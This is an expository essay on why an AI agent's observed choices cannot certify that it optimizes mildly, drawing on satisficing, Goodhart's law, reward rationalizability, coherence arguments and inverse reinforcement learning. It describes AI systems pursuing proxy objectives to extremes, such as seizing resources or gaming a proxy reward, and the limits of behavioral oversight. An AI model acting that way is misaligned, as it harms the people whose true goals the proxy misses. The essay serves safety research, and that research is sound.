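# Why Behavioral Data Alone Cannot Certify That an AI Agent Optimizes Mildly

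## Maximizing, satisficing and mild optimization

Mild optimization means pursuing a goal without searching for extreme ways to score higher on it, a property AI safety researchers would like artificial agents to have. Most theories of rational choice describe a maximizer, an agent that picks the option scoring highest on its objective. A satisficer accepts an option that reaches a set threshold and does not look for the best one. Satisficing is one attempt at mild optimization. Anyone deciding whether to trust such an agent will probably start with its past choices, but a satisficer and a maximizer can make the same choices.

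### Simon's proposal

The idea of satisficing comes from the American social scientist Herbert Simon. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he set out to replace the textbook "economic man", who knows the alternatives open to him, can work out the result of each, and ranks all the results on a single scale. Simon found no evidence that people carry out such computations in choices of any complexity. They could hardly do so in chess, where the next sixteen moves from a middle-game position can be played in about 10^24 legal ways. Simon looked for a clearly good move instead of the best one, and in each of two positions he had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play.

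Simon's plainest example is the sale of a house. The seller settles on $15,000 as an acceptable price, and the pay-off is 1 for any satisfactory price and 0 for any other. One objection is that a rational seller would rather have $25,000 than $16,000, although both count as 1. Part of Simon's answer is that offers may arrive one at a time, and the seller may have to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. The seller then takes the first satisfactory offer, so the sale price depends on the order of the offers as well as their size. In chess, nothing outside the player fixes the order in which moves are considered, and Simon admitted that no theory could predict which of several winning moves a player would pick.

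In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) described a satisficing decision maker as one who forms an aspiration about how good an alternative to find and stops searching at the first alternative that meets it. The aspiration rises when good alternatives are plentiful and falls when they are scarce. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) adds that satisficing targets a range of acceptable outcomes and that behavior changes once the agent is inside that range, so satisficing is more than a way to approximate optimizing with less effort.

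Simon also saw that the two kinds of agent can behave alike. In an appendix to the 1955 paper, he worked out the lowest offer a seller should accept each day if the seller knows the probabilities of future offers and wants the highest expected sale price. That threshold equals the price the seller can expect to get by waiting. This seller is a maximizer, but looks just like a satisficer to someone who sees only which offers are rejected and accepted, because the seller turns down everything below some threshold and takes the first offer above it.

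### Why an imperfect objective calls for mildness

Simon's argument rests on the chooser having too little knowledge and too little time to compute. Safety researchers instead expect machines to become very good at finding the maximum, but they doubt that the objective will be right.

Taylor et al. (2016) illustrate the problem with a system that is told to make paperclips and uses every resource it can reach to make as many as physically possible. Asking for only 1,000 paperclips does not help much, since the system can spend the same resources on making sure that it made 1,000 and that its sensors did not miscount. People want the system to "not try so hard," as Taylor et al. put it, and to reach its goals pretty well, with pretty high probability, by plans that are clever enough. In 2016 many AI systems were mild simply because they were weak, and Taylor et al. warned that designers could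 rely on this less and less as systems improved.

They also quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell on why extremes are dangerous. When an objective depends on only some of the variables that an agent can affect, the agent will often push the others to extreme values if doing so raises the score even slightly. If people care about one of those other variables, they may find the result very bad even though the score is excellent.

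According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) distinguishes four mechanisms behind this, of which the extremal one matters most here. A proxy (a measurable stand-in for the real goal) can track that goal well across ordinary options but poorly among the options that score highest on the proxy. Under weak optimization this failure may never show, because the agent does not reach those options. Good conduct from a weakly optimizing agent is therefore poor evidence of what would happen if the same proxy were optimized more strongly.

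Experiments show that proxy and true rewards can diverge. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), researchers trained a legal-reasoning model on a proxy reward for surface features of its answers and also tracked the true reward. Over about 15,000 reward calls, the proxy rose from -0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. The extra optimization was only wasted in that case, but it can also do harm. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites Gao, Schulman and Hilton's finding that optimizing against an imperfect learned reward can eventually lower performance on a more trustworthy one.

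Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, formalize this worry by comparing an agent that maximizes a proxy with a policy chosen in complete ignorance, which is useless but mostly harmless. They prove that, under their conditions, a capable maximizer does worse than the ignorant policy unless the proxy carries an impractically large amount of information about what the designer wants. They then penalize the agent for straying from the ignorant policy. They show that, however little information the designer can convey, the agent beats that policy with some proxy and some positive level of optimization pressure. This result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, shows that such a level exists but not how to find it. The main theorem on catastrophe assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another. A second theorem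 loosens that assumption by letting the agent generalize within groups of similar outcomes.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, are more pessimistic about finding the right level of optimization. Drawing on earlier mathematical work, they argue that optimizing hard stays useful if extreme values are more common in the true goal than in the proxy's error, but that further optimizing does harm if extreme values are sufficiently more common in the error. The proofs cover particular families of distributions. Nobody can write the true goal as a formula, so nobody can measure the error, and Maier and colleagues conclude that it is impossible to locate in advance the point where optimizing starts to do harm.

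Neither capping an AI's utility nor having it satisfice guarantees mild optimization. *Mild optimization*, a wiki page on the online forum LessWrong, explains why with the example of an AI asked to paint one car pink. If the AI maximizes expected utility, with a utility of 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, it will still prefer a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success to one with a 0.999 chance, however much energy and matter it uses. If the AI instead accepts any plan with at least a 0.95 chance, it can choose a mild plan, but a plan with a 0.99999999 chance is also acceptable, however extreme its methods. Taylor et al. similarly note that satisficing works fine if the system finds easy strategies before extreme ones, which may not always happen. Other designs try to address this problem, such as the quantilizer, which samples from the better part of a trusted range of actions.

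### A purchasing agent with three plans

Suppose a company uses a purchasing agent to secure 100 parts. The agent has up to three plans: W succeeds with probability 0.60, P with probability 0.97, and Q with probability 0.99. The agent is a satisficer with a threshold of 0.95. It examines the plans available that day in the order W, P, Q and takes the first whose probability of success reaches the threshold.

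| Menu | What the agent examines | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| W, P | W falls short; P passes | P |
| W, Q | W falls short; Q passes | Q |
| P, Q | P passes; the agent never reaches Q | P |
| W, P, Q | W falls short; P passes; the agent never reaches Q | P |

A menu is the set of plans available to the agent at one choice, such as P and Q on a day when W is unavailable. A menu with only one plan leaves the agent no choice. If that plan is W, which is below the threshold, the example follows Simon in letting the aspiration level fall, so the agent takes W.

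A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or its probabilities over actions, in every situation. "Reorder whenever fewer than 20 parts remain" is a policy for a simple stockroom. The purchasing agent's policy covers the menus in the table and every menu it has not yet faced.

A policy can be based on a reward function or a utility function. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each state, such as plus one for ordering when stock is low and minus one for ordering when the shelves are full, and an agent may maximize the sum over time. A utility function scores outcomes, for instance 1 if all 100 parts arrive and 0 otherwise. Terminology varies, and Marklund and colleagues call a score on outcomes a reward function.

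Evidence about an agent also comes in two kinds. Behavioral data are the inputs the agent received and the actions it took, but not how it chose those actions. The first and last columns of the table are behavioral data. Process evidence is about how the agent made a choice. The middle column is process evidence, as would be a log showing that the program stopped before it computed any figure for Q.

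### Three separate questions

People who ask whether an agent is mild often conflate what it wants, how it decides, and what it will do in new situations. Simon's definition of substantive rationality gives them a respectable reason to do so. Behavior is substantively rational when it suits the actor's goals within the limits of the situation, so the goals are the only thing about the actor that matters, and the environment determines the rest. An observer who assumes perfect maximizing has already specified how the agent decides, and needs only its goal to predict what it will do. Without that assumption, the three questions need separate answers.

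A maximizer with the same utility function as the purchasing agent, 1 for a full delivery and 0 otherwise, chooses Q from the menu of P and Q, while the purchasing agent, a satisficer, chooses P. Agents that decide differently can also make the same choices. A maximizer whose utility stops rising at a success probability of 0.95, and which breaks ties in the order W, P, Q, makes every choice in the table.

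Knowing how the agent decides may not be enough to predict what it will do. Suppose a new plan, R, succeeds with probability 0.999 because it buys up the country's entire stock of the part. The satisficer takes R if it examines R first, but takes P as before if it examines R last. The four choices in the table are the same in both cases, so an observer who knew that the agent was a satisficer with a threshold of 0.95 would still not know whether it would take R.

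Simon met the same difficulty in economics. Demand curves generally slope downward, and economists had counted this as evidence that consumers maximize utility. But the economist Gary Becker had shown that many other decision rules, some of them quite irrational, produce the same slope, because a change in prices changes what people can afford. Simon wanted to stop relying on aggregate figures and instead watch firms make their decisions, which is the equivalent of gathering process evidence about an agent.

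### What it takes to certify mildness

Certifying a property means establishing it for all situations in a stated scope, including those that nobody has observed. Evidence for a property only has to make it more likely than it was before. For example, a hundred modest purchases are evidence that the next will be modest too, but they do not certify that it will be.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the distinction precise for errors in an objective. Let H(π) be the true value of a policy π, and S(π) the score the designers use in its place. If the two differ by at most ε for every policy in a finite set, an agent that maximizes S over that set loses at most 2ε of true value. Let a be the agent's policy and b the policy in the set with the highest true value. Then H(b) ≤ S(b) + ε ≤ S(a) + ε ≤ H(a) + 2ε, where the second inequality holds because a has the highest score.

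Every step depends on the error being below ε for every policy. If testers have confirmed this only for the policies they tried, the argument fails at S(a), because optimization may well lead to a policy they did not try, where the error could be much larger. More tests shrink the untested part of the set, but bounding the error on the rest still requires a further assumption about how it behaves there.

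The same goes for mildness. If the scope is the menus that W, P and Q can form, a tester can present all seven to the agent. If the agent always makes the same choice from the same menu, the tester then knows what it chooses from each one, but not how it makes those choices or what it would choose from the menu that includes R. A deployed purchasing agent will encounter plans that no tester thought to list.

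Behavioral data can refute the claim that an agent is mild. An agent that buys up the national stock when P was available has failed to be mild, whatever its procedure. Behavioral data can also support the claim when combined with assumptions, such as that the agent keeps a fixed threshold and examines modest plans first. The data alone cannot establish the claim, because agents that decide in different ways, and would treat R differently, can produce the same record. This limit applies when the evidence consists only of inputs and actions and the claim is about the agent's procedure or untested situations. Evidence about the agent's decision process, or a proof based on how it was built, could still certify that it is mild.

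## Why every policy is optimal for some reward function

For any policy an agent follows, an observer can write down a reward function that makes the policy optimal, meaning that no other policy earns more reward. Every policy is therefore rationalizable, which is why a maximizer can match the purchasing agent's four choices. The proof takes a few lines, and most of the disagreement among researchers is about what follows from it.

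### A reward for what the agent does anyway

The usual setting is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state and takes an action, and the state and action determine the reward and the probabilities of the next state. "Markov" means that the path to the current state doesn't affect either one. With a discount of 0.9, a reward is multiplied by 0.9 for each step of delay. The agent's return is the sum of its discounted rewards.

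Take any deterministic policy π, which assigns one action π(s) to each state s, and define a reward function as follows:

R(s, a) = 1 if a = π(s), and 0 otherwise.

If the process never ends, an agent that follows π collects 1 at every step, for a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. No policy can collect more than 1 at any step, so 10 is the maximum return and π is optimal. An agent that deviates once, at the first step, and then follows π collects 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, whichever state the deviation leads to, because π collects 1 per step from every state. Any policy that sometimes deviates in a state it can reach has a return of less than 10.

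The proof needs a small change if the process can end. Suppose that in some state π's action is to stop, which earns 1 and then nothing more. An agent that continues instead, and follows π from then on, may earn up to 9. A reward of 0 for following π and −1 for deviating fixes this, because π then earns 0 and any deviation makes the total negative.

For the purchasing agent, the state is the day's menu. The reward function gives 1 for the item the satisficer takes from each menu, such as P from the menu of P and Q, or Q from the menu of W and Q. A maximizer of this reward does exactly what the satisficer does. But the reward function only restates the policy as numbers, so it can't predict the agent's choices. To fill in the entry for a menu that includes R, the observer must already know what the agent takes from that menu.

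An even simpler reward function gives 0 for every action in every state. Every policy then earns 0, so every policy is optimal. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell noted this case in 2000, in early work on inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a reward function from behavior. An observer might dismiss the zero reward because it fits every policy equally well, but that objection does not apply to the indicator reward (the one that gives 1 for π's actions), which ranks π above any policy that can reach a state where it differs from π.

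### Policies that mix actions

Suppose an agent chooses randomly between actions P and Q, taking P 70% of the time and Q 30%. Under an ordinary reward, its expected return is the weighted average of the returns from the two actions. If either action had a higher return, the agent would do better by always taking it, so the mixture is optimal only if the two returns are equal.

We can produce the tie by giving a reward of 1 to every action the policy sometimes takes and 0 to the rest. The 70/30 policy is then optimal, but so are a 50/50 policy and one that always takes P. The same construction makes a quantilizer optimal if every action in the top fraction it samples from gets 1 and the rest get 0. An ordinary reward function can therefore make any random policy optimal, but it can't explain why the policy takes each action as often as it does.

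Another kind of objective can. Entropy measures how random a choice is: it is zero when the agent is certain to take one action and highest when all actions are equally likely. An entropy-regularized objective adds a bonus for entropy to the reward at every step. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give the equations for the optimal policy π* under such an objective. With the weight on entropy set to 1, and a reward that depends only on state and action, they become:

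π*(a|s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ_b exp Q(s, b)

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[log Σ_b exp Q(s′, b)]

Here π*(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, γ is the discount factor, s′ is the next state, and Q(s, a) is the value of taking a in s, including future entropy bonuses. Exactly one function Q satisfies the second equation.

Let π be any policy with full support, meaning it gives every action positive probability, and let R(s, a) = log π(a|s). Then Q(s, a) = log π(a|s) solves both equations. Σ_b exp Q(s′, b) is the sum of π's probabilities in s′, which is 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0. The second equation therefore reduces to Q = R, which holds because both equal log π(a|s). The first equation then gives π*(a|s) = π(a|s), so π is the optimal policy. Without full support, R would be minus infinity for any action with probability 0.

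In the 70/30 example, the reward is log 0.7 = −0.357 for P and log 0.3 = −1.204 for Q. The agent's mixture has an average reward of −0.611 and an entropy of 0.611, which sum to 0. An even split totals −0.087, and always taking P totals −0.357. Randomness in an agent's choices is therefore not evidence against maximization if the observer may choose the form of the objective as well as the reward.

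### Utilities over whole histories

An agent with a memory may act differently on two visits to the same state. For example, the purchasing agent might switch suppliers after two late deliveries. The proof still works if the score depends on the whole history so far instead of the present state. The score is then 1 for the action the agent would take after that history and 0 for any other.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used this version against a well-known argument that advanced AI will be dangerous. The argument begins with "coherence" theorems about preferences. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) gives the example of someone who prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces, and quinces to apples. That person will pay a little to swap an apple for a quince, the quince for a pear, and the pear for the original apple, ending up with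 the same fruit and less money. According to the coherence arguments, an agent that avoids all such predictable losses must be maximizing expected utility. The argument continues that a highly capable AI would presumably avoid them, so it would be a maximizer, and that maximizers with slightly wrong goals are dangerous.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, reconstructs Shah's objection with a creature that only twitches on the ground. Its utility function assigns 1 to whatever the creature does after each possible history of the world, and 0 to anything else. The creature therefore maximizes expected utility perfectly, yet it threatens nobody. If every behavior maximizes some utility function, learning that an AI maximizes expected utility rules out no behavior and so cannot by itself show that the AI is dangerous.

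The theorems do not exclude such utilities, because they place no limits on what an agent may care about. In Grace's example, a traveler pays to fly to Paris and then pays again to fly home. The traveler has spent money to end up in the same place, but wanted the trip and so has lost nothing by their own standards. If an agent may care about entire histories, any apparent waste can be something it wanted. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), an early blog post in this debate, broadly agrees with Shah but treats the issue as more complex than Shah did.

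### What could give the label content

One reply to Shah is that the theorems were meant to show that expected-utility maximization is the right mathematical model for an agent that already has goals, not that an arbitrary system has goals. This seems a fair defense of the theorems, but Shah's problem remains for someone observing an unknown agent, because part of what the observer wants to find out is whether the agent has goals in the relevant sense.

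Another approach is to restrict what the utility function may depend on. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024) considers a world without chance in which the agent values only the state at some final time. Some policies are then optimal only if all final states have the same value, in which case every policy is optimal. Consider an agent that could move from any state to any other but always stays where it is. For staying in state A to be optimal, A must be worth at least as much to the agent as B, and for staying in B to be optimal, B must be worth at least as much as A. The same holds for every pair, so the agent must value all states equally. With this restriction, behavior can refute the claim that an agent is a maximizer. But the restriction needs some other justification, because nothing in the agent's behavior shows that it cares only about the final state.

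Grace objects to Shah's conclusion on different grounds. Grace argues that coherence can matter without ruling out any behavior, because it may still make some behaviors more likely than others. It also applies to an agent's actual preferences and beliefs, regardless of what an observer could read into its actions. Grace imagines an assistant that agrees to buy a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to $7 a week for morning classes, and then takes $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. An observer could explain this by supposing that the assistant likes agreeing to things. But if it actually prefers better memberships and lower prices, and weighs the two inconsistently from one offer to the next, it is wasting money by its own standards. If it can notice and correct this, its later behavior will change.

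AI Impacts lists conditions for pressure toward coherence to change an agent. The agent must be able to detect its inconsistency, stand to lose enough from it to make fixing it a priority, respond to that loss by becoming coherent, and be able to alter its own preferences. The pressure exists "all things equal", but it may be so weak that it often makes no difference. Grace points out that it has not made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years.

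Grace's reply makes the problem harder for someone with only behavioral data. Grace compares two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is happy to stay there, while the other cannot agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The second car will probably drive off once the couple settles the argument, but an observer who sees only the cars cannot tell which is which. If coherence pressure depends on an agent's internal preferences, predicting the effects of that pressure requires process evidence.

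More recently, the argument has turned to training. Reinforcement learning often scores an AI on the result of a long task, and strategies that go around in circles score badly. Some researchers therefore expect training to eliminate agents that care about particular sequences of motions for their own sake, and to leave agents that care about outcomes. Others agree that this may well happen, but reply that it is a prediction about how developers will train AI and does not follow from any coherence theorem. The case for danger then needs both a reason to think that the agent cares about outcomes and a reason to think that a very capable agent of that kind would do harm. Shah's construction shows that the first reason cannot be left out. The fact that the agent's choices maximize something does not provide that reason, though evidence about how developers trained the agent could help to.

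### What optimal behavior reveals about the reward

The proofs above construct a reward function for which a given policy is optimal. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the same policy, but assumes that the agent is optimal for some unknown reward and tries to infer that reward. The reward is identifiable if the data and this assumption determine it uniquely. They usually do not, even with unlimited data, and Skalse and colleagues characterize exactly how much ambiguity remains.

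Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which policies are optimal. Neither does "potential shaping", which assigns a number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. Over a whole run, these additions cancel except for −Φ of the starting state, because each later state's number is added on arrival and subtracted on departure, with the same discount. The remaining term is the same for every policy.

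The full family of changes is larger still. Any function Ψ that assigns a number to each state s can serve as the new measure of how good it is to be there. The rewards must then make the expected reward plus γ times the expected Ψ of the next state equal to Ψ(s) for the optimal actions and less than Ψ(s) for all others. Skalse and colleagues prove that these are exactly the changes that preserve the optimal actions. The indicator reward meets this condition with Ψ equal to 10 everywhere, because π's action gives 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 and any other action gives 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. So if an agent's real objective makes π's action the single best one in every state, observing its optimal behavior in that environment can never distinguish the real objective from the indicator reward.

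The theorem assumes that the agent takes every optimal action with positive probability, so an observer can at least rule out the zero reward if the agent never takes some action. An observer can learn more from noisy choices. If the agent picks better actions more often, by an amount that depends in a known way on how much better they are, the observer can infer the size of those differences from its mistakes. This determines the reward up to potential shaping and one other kind of change, which moves reward between the possible results of an action without altering the action's expected reward.

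This last ambiguity is harmless for predicting behavior in the same environment but can be serious in a new one. Suppose that in testing a supplier delivers on time half the time. A reward of 1 whether the parts come on time or late gives ordering an expected value of 1. So does a reward of −125.25 for parts on time and 127.25 for late ones, and an agent with either reward behaves in the same way. If the supplier improves after deployment and delivers on time 90% of the time, the expected value of ordering is still 1 under the first reward but −100 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever an action's possible results have different probabilities in the new environment, a reward that fits the old behavior perfectly can give the action any expected value. This particular ambiguity disappears if a reward may depend only on the state and action, and not on what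 happens afterward.

Observing the agent in several environments can remove much of the uncertainty about its reward function. Suppose a delivery robot always turns left at a junction, and the parts depot is on the left. Both a reward for reaching the depot and a reward for turning left explain this behavior. If a tester moves the depot to the right, a robot that maximizes the first reward will turn right, while one that maximizes the second will still turn left.

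*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) turns this idea into a method. It separates "representational" ambiguity, which it regards as superficial, from "experimental" ambiguity, which arises because the observer has not seen the agent in the right environments. An observer who can choose environments freely can eliminate experimental ambiguity using on the order of log(d/ε) of them, where d reflects the size of the problem and ε is the error allowed, so doubling d adds only a fixed amount to the bound. The paper also gives a simpler procedure for observers with fewer environments to choose from and only a few demonstrations. In a maze, this procedure clearly outperformed methods that learn from a single environment. A follow-up, *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), aims to find rewards that carry over to new tasks, and criticizes earlier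 work for trying only to mimic optimal behavior in the given environments.

These results help an observer who already knows that the agent is optimal and that its reward stays the same across environments. If the reward can depend on which environment the agent is in, no test can rule out the indicator reward, which is high for turning left in one environment and for turning right in the other. And if the agent is a satisficer, the method can return a reward that the agent does not have, because the observer assumed the wrong planner (the procedure that turns a reward into a policy).

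### When many policies are good enough

So far, each reward function has had to account for only one policy. A satisficer may count many policies as good enough, so a reward function that captures its standard would have to score every acceptable policy above every unacceptable one. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that for some sets of acceptable policies, no Markov reward function does this.

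Suppose the purchasing agent orders first for one depot and then for another, from supplier X or supplier Y. Parts from X and Y do not fit together, so it is acceptable to use X for both depots or Y for both, but not to mix them. The state at the second depot does not include what the agent ordered for the first. Each policy's score is then a reward for the first choice plus a reward for the second:

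score(XX) + score(YY) = score(XY) + score(YX)

Both sides contain the same four rewards, so they must be equal. But if the two acceptable policies, XX and YY, each scored higher than the two mixed ones, the left side would be larger. So no Markov reward can pick out both XX and YY, although the indicator reward can pick out either one alone.

Another failure involves states that the agent never reaches. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) discusses an example in which the only acceptable policy takes one action in a left-hand state and another in a right-hand state, but the left-hand action keeps the agent from ever reaching the right-hand state. A policy that differs only in the right-hand state therefore earns the same reward, so no Markov reward can rank it lower. This is why the indicator proof established a strict advantage only over policies that deviate in states they can reach.

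Abel and colleagues also supply efficient algorithms that construct a suitable reward function or determine that none exists. One way around the limit is to include more information in the state. If the second depot's state recorded the first order, a reward for matching it would work. Another way is to use several scores at once. Miura (2023) proves in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* that a reward with several components can characterize every set of deterministic policies apart from degenerate cases. In the depot example, one score could rule out X followed by Y and a second could rule out Y followed by X.

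So some satisficers' standards cannot be expressed as Markov reward functions. But this does little to help an observer with only behavioral data, who sees the policy the agent followed and not the others it would have accepted. If the agent orders from X both times, the indicator reward for XX fits its behavior perfectly. Even if one copy of the agent always orders from X and another always orders from Y, the observer can assign each copy its own reward.

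We can therefore describe a satisficer's policy as maximizing a reward, but that is not evidence against its mildness. A maximizer of the full indicator reward acts exactly as the satisficer does in every situation, including untested ones, so it is no more dangerous. There is reason for safety concern only if a different maximizer, such as one with a capped utility, also fits the observed behavior, has an objective the agent could plausibly have acquired, and would do something harmful when a new option appears.

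## What choices from menus reveal about satisficing

Economists faced this problem with people before anyone raised it about AI agents. They usually work with standard choice data, which list the menus a person faced and the option the person took from each. Aguiar, Boccardi and Dean (2015), in *Satisficing and Stochastic Choice*, write that economists have long known that such data cannot separate satisficing from utility maximization. The details of this limitation depend on the order in which the agent examines the options, called the search order, and an observer who sees only menus and choices has to make an assumption about that order.

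### A search order that never changes

If a satisficer examines options in the same order every time, some maximizer will make the same choices. That maximizer ranks the acceptable options first, in the order the satisficer examines them, then the unacceptable ones from best to worst. For the purchasing agent, this gives the ranking P, Q, W.

If a menu contains an acceptable option, the satisficer takes the first one it examines, which is also the highest-ranked option on the menu. If the menu contains none, the satisficer examines everything and takes the best option, which is again the highest-ranked. So an agent that maximizes this ranking makes the same choice as the satisficer from every menu. Any numbers in the right order can serve as its utility function, such as 3 for P, 2 for Q and 1 for W.

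Conversely, an agent that maximizes a ranking without ties makes the same choices as a satisficer that accepts any option and examines options from the top of the ranking down. Satisficing with a fixed search order therefore gives the same predictions as utility maximization, as Dean (2017) points out in the lecture *Search and Satisficing*.

Choice data can still rule out both a maximizer with a fixed ranking and a satisficer with a fixed threshold and search order. For example, neither would take P from the menu of P and Q but take Q when W is also available. *Search and Satisficing*, an experimental paper by Caplin, Dean and Martin, notes that satisficing has testable implications for choice data only if the search order never changes. But the choices of every maximizer with a strict ranking also satisfy those implications.

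The ranking P, Q, W would be a strange goal for a purchasing agent, because P is less likely to succeed than Q. An observer could reject this ranking if they knew that the agent preferred any higher chance of success, but they can't learn that from the choices. *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2008) describes someone who receives two candidates' files in an alphabetical pile and chooses candidate A. An observer might conclude that this person thinks A is better, when the person ignored the contents and took the file on top.

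A tester who controls the order of the options can learn more. Suppose the purchasing agent examines plans in the order it receives them, and the tester swaps P and Q. A maximizer with a strict ranking makes the same choice, while the satisficer switches from P to Q. But a maximizer that ranks P and Q equally can also switch. Rubinstein and Salant (2006), in *A model of choice from lists*, consider a satisficer that takes the first satisfactory option, or the last option if none is satisfactory. They show that it chooses exactly like a maximizer that ranks all satisfactory options equally, ranks all unsatisfactory options equally below them, and breaks ties by taking the first satisfactory option or the last unsatisfactory one.

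The equivalence with strict maximizing also fails for endless streams of options, such as recommendations that keep arriving. Bhardwaj and Chatterjee (2022), in *Decisions over Sequences*, find that rational choice is then a special case of one form of satisficing. Some satisficers' choices would therefore rule out rational choice, but observing a rational chooser would not rule out satisficing.

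### A search order that can change

Aguiar and colleagues work with choice frequencies, meaning the probability that the agent takes each option from each menu. Their satisficer has a fixed utility function and threshold, but it searches in a random order, and the probabilities of the orders may change from menu to menu. The satisficer takes the first option it finds that reaches the threshold, or the best option on the menu if none does. Their Proposition 1 is that this model fits any data set.

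If the threshold is below the utility of every option, the agent takes whatever it examines first, so the probability that it chooses an option is the probability that it examines that option first. The observer can assume different probabilities for each menu. Suppose an agent takes P 70% of the time from the menu of P and Q, but takes Q 90% of the time once W is added. The observer can explain these choices by assuming that the agent finds all three plans acceptable, examines P first in 70% of its searches on the smaller menu, and examines Q first in 90% of its searches on the larger one.

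The same trick works for an agent that always takes W over P, P over Q, and Q over W, a cycle that no ranking can explain. *Economic Insights from “Neuroeconomic” Data* (Caplin and Dean, 2008) makes a similar point about sequential search in general. Someone who takes x over y on one occasion and y over x on another may not have noticed x the second time.

This version of satisficing would have fitted any record, so fitting the observed one is no evidence for it. The search probabilities restate the choice frequencies, much as the indicator reward restates a policy.

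### A search order in which anything can come first

To make satisficing testable, Aguiar and colleagues assume full support, meaning that every option on every menu has some chance of being examined first. They also assume that no two options have the same utility. The agent then sometimes chooses each acceptable option from every menu that includes it, and never chooses an unacceptable option when an acceptable one is available.

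In their example, the menu contains a, b and c, of which only a and b are acceptable. The agent searches in one of six orders:

| Search order | Probability | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 1/12 | a |
| a, c, b | 1/6 | a |
| b, a, c | 1/3 | b |
| b, c, a | 1/24 | b |
| c, a, b | 1/8 | a |
| c, b, a | 1/4 | b |

Across all rows, the agent takes a with frequency 3/8 and b with frequency 5/8. It examines c first in 3/8 of its searches but never takes it. If all three options were below the threshold, the agent would examine all of them and take the best, so its choice would no longer be random.

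Aguiar and colleagues prove that choice frequencies fit a full-support satisficer if and only if they satisfy two axioms. One axiom says that if the agent takes an option only some of the time from one menu, it must take that option at least some of the time from every menu that includes it. An agent violates this axiom if it always takes *a* when *a* is available, but takes *b* half the time from the menu of *b* and *c*. If the agent were a full-support satisficer, the random choice would mean that *b* is acceptable, so the agent would sometimes examine *b* before *a* and take it.

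The other axiom is the Strong Axiom of Revealed Preference, a standard consistency condition in economics. An agent reveals that it likes x at least as much as y if it sometimes takes x from a menu that includes y. If it also never takes y from that menu, it reveals that it strictly prefers x. The axiom rules out cycles. If a chain of such comparisons leads from x to y, the agent must never reveal a strict preference for y over x on any menu. For example, an agent that always takes a over b, b over c, and c over a violates the axiom.

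With complete data, meaning exact choice frequencies for every possible menu, the observer can work out which options are acceptable and how the agent ranks the unacceptable ones. For each menu, the observer also learns how likely the agent is to reach each acceptable option before the other acceptable ones. The agent's ranking of the acceptable options stays hidden because it never affects a choice. With incomplete data, even the set of acceptable options may be uncertain.

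Complete data are hard to collect because 20 options form 1,048,575 menus. However, Aguiar and colleagues need only the 1,330 menus of two or three options to find which options are acceptable. A tester would have to present each menu many times to estimate how often each option is chosen, and this repetition is easier with software that can restart from the same state than with a person.

### A maximizer with a flat top

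Aguiar and colleagues also remark that a different kind of agent produces exactly the same data as the full-support satisficer. This agent compares every option on the menu, and its utility function ranks the best options equally but has no ties below them. When several of the best options are available, it picks one at random, giving each some chance.

In the example, this agent could value a and b at 1 and c at 0. It examines all three options every time and breaks the tie in favor of a with probability 3/8. In general, the satisficer's acceptable options become the maximizer's highest-valued options, and the probability that the satisficer reaches a given acceptable option first becomes the probability that this option wins the tie. The translation works in both directions and on every menu. Testing the axioms can therefore refute both models together, but it can never favor one over the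 other. If the agent may also be indifferent between unacceptable options, only the Strong Axiom remains, and a maximizer that breaks ties randomly at every level of value fits the data.

Like the flat-top maximizer, a maximizer that occasionally makes mistakes can pass as a satisficer. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, discuss an agent that chooses x over y 99% of the time and never chooses a third option, z, when x or y is available. The agent could be indifferent between x and y, but they find it more plausible that it strictly prefers x and occasionally makes a mistake or has a change of mood. Its choice frequencies satisfy both satisficing axioms under either explanation.

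Stricter assumptions about search don't remove the ambiguity. If the probabilities of the search orders are the same for all menus, apart from skipping unavailable options, the data must also satisfy a condition called total monotonicity. This implies that adding an option to a menu can never make the agent more likely to choose another, and that any drop it causes in another option's probability can be no larger when the menu already has more options. For example, an agent violates the condition if it chooses a over b 20% of the time, 19% if either c or d is added, and 17% if both are, because adding c lowers the probability of a by one percentage point without d on the menu but by two with it. This version of satisficing is easier to refute, but any data that fit it also fit a random utility model, in which a maximizer draws a new utility function for each choice.

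Another way to make satisficing testable is to limit how many options can count as good enough. *Order-k Rationality* (Barberà, de Clippel and colleagues, 2019) requires the agent's choice to be among the top k options on the menu, where the observer sets k in advance. This test works even if the observer never sees the search order. But an agent that always takes one of the top two of ten options could be a maximizer that overlooks at most one option, since it would take the second best whenever it overlooked the best. *Satisficing Equilibrium* (2024) extends the test to games and reaches the same limit, because an observer cannot tell from the data whether a player overlooked some options or stopped at a good enough one.

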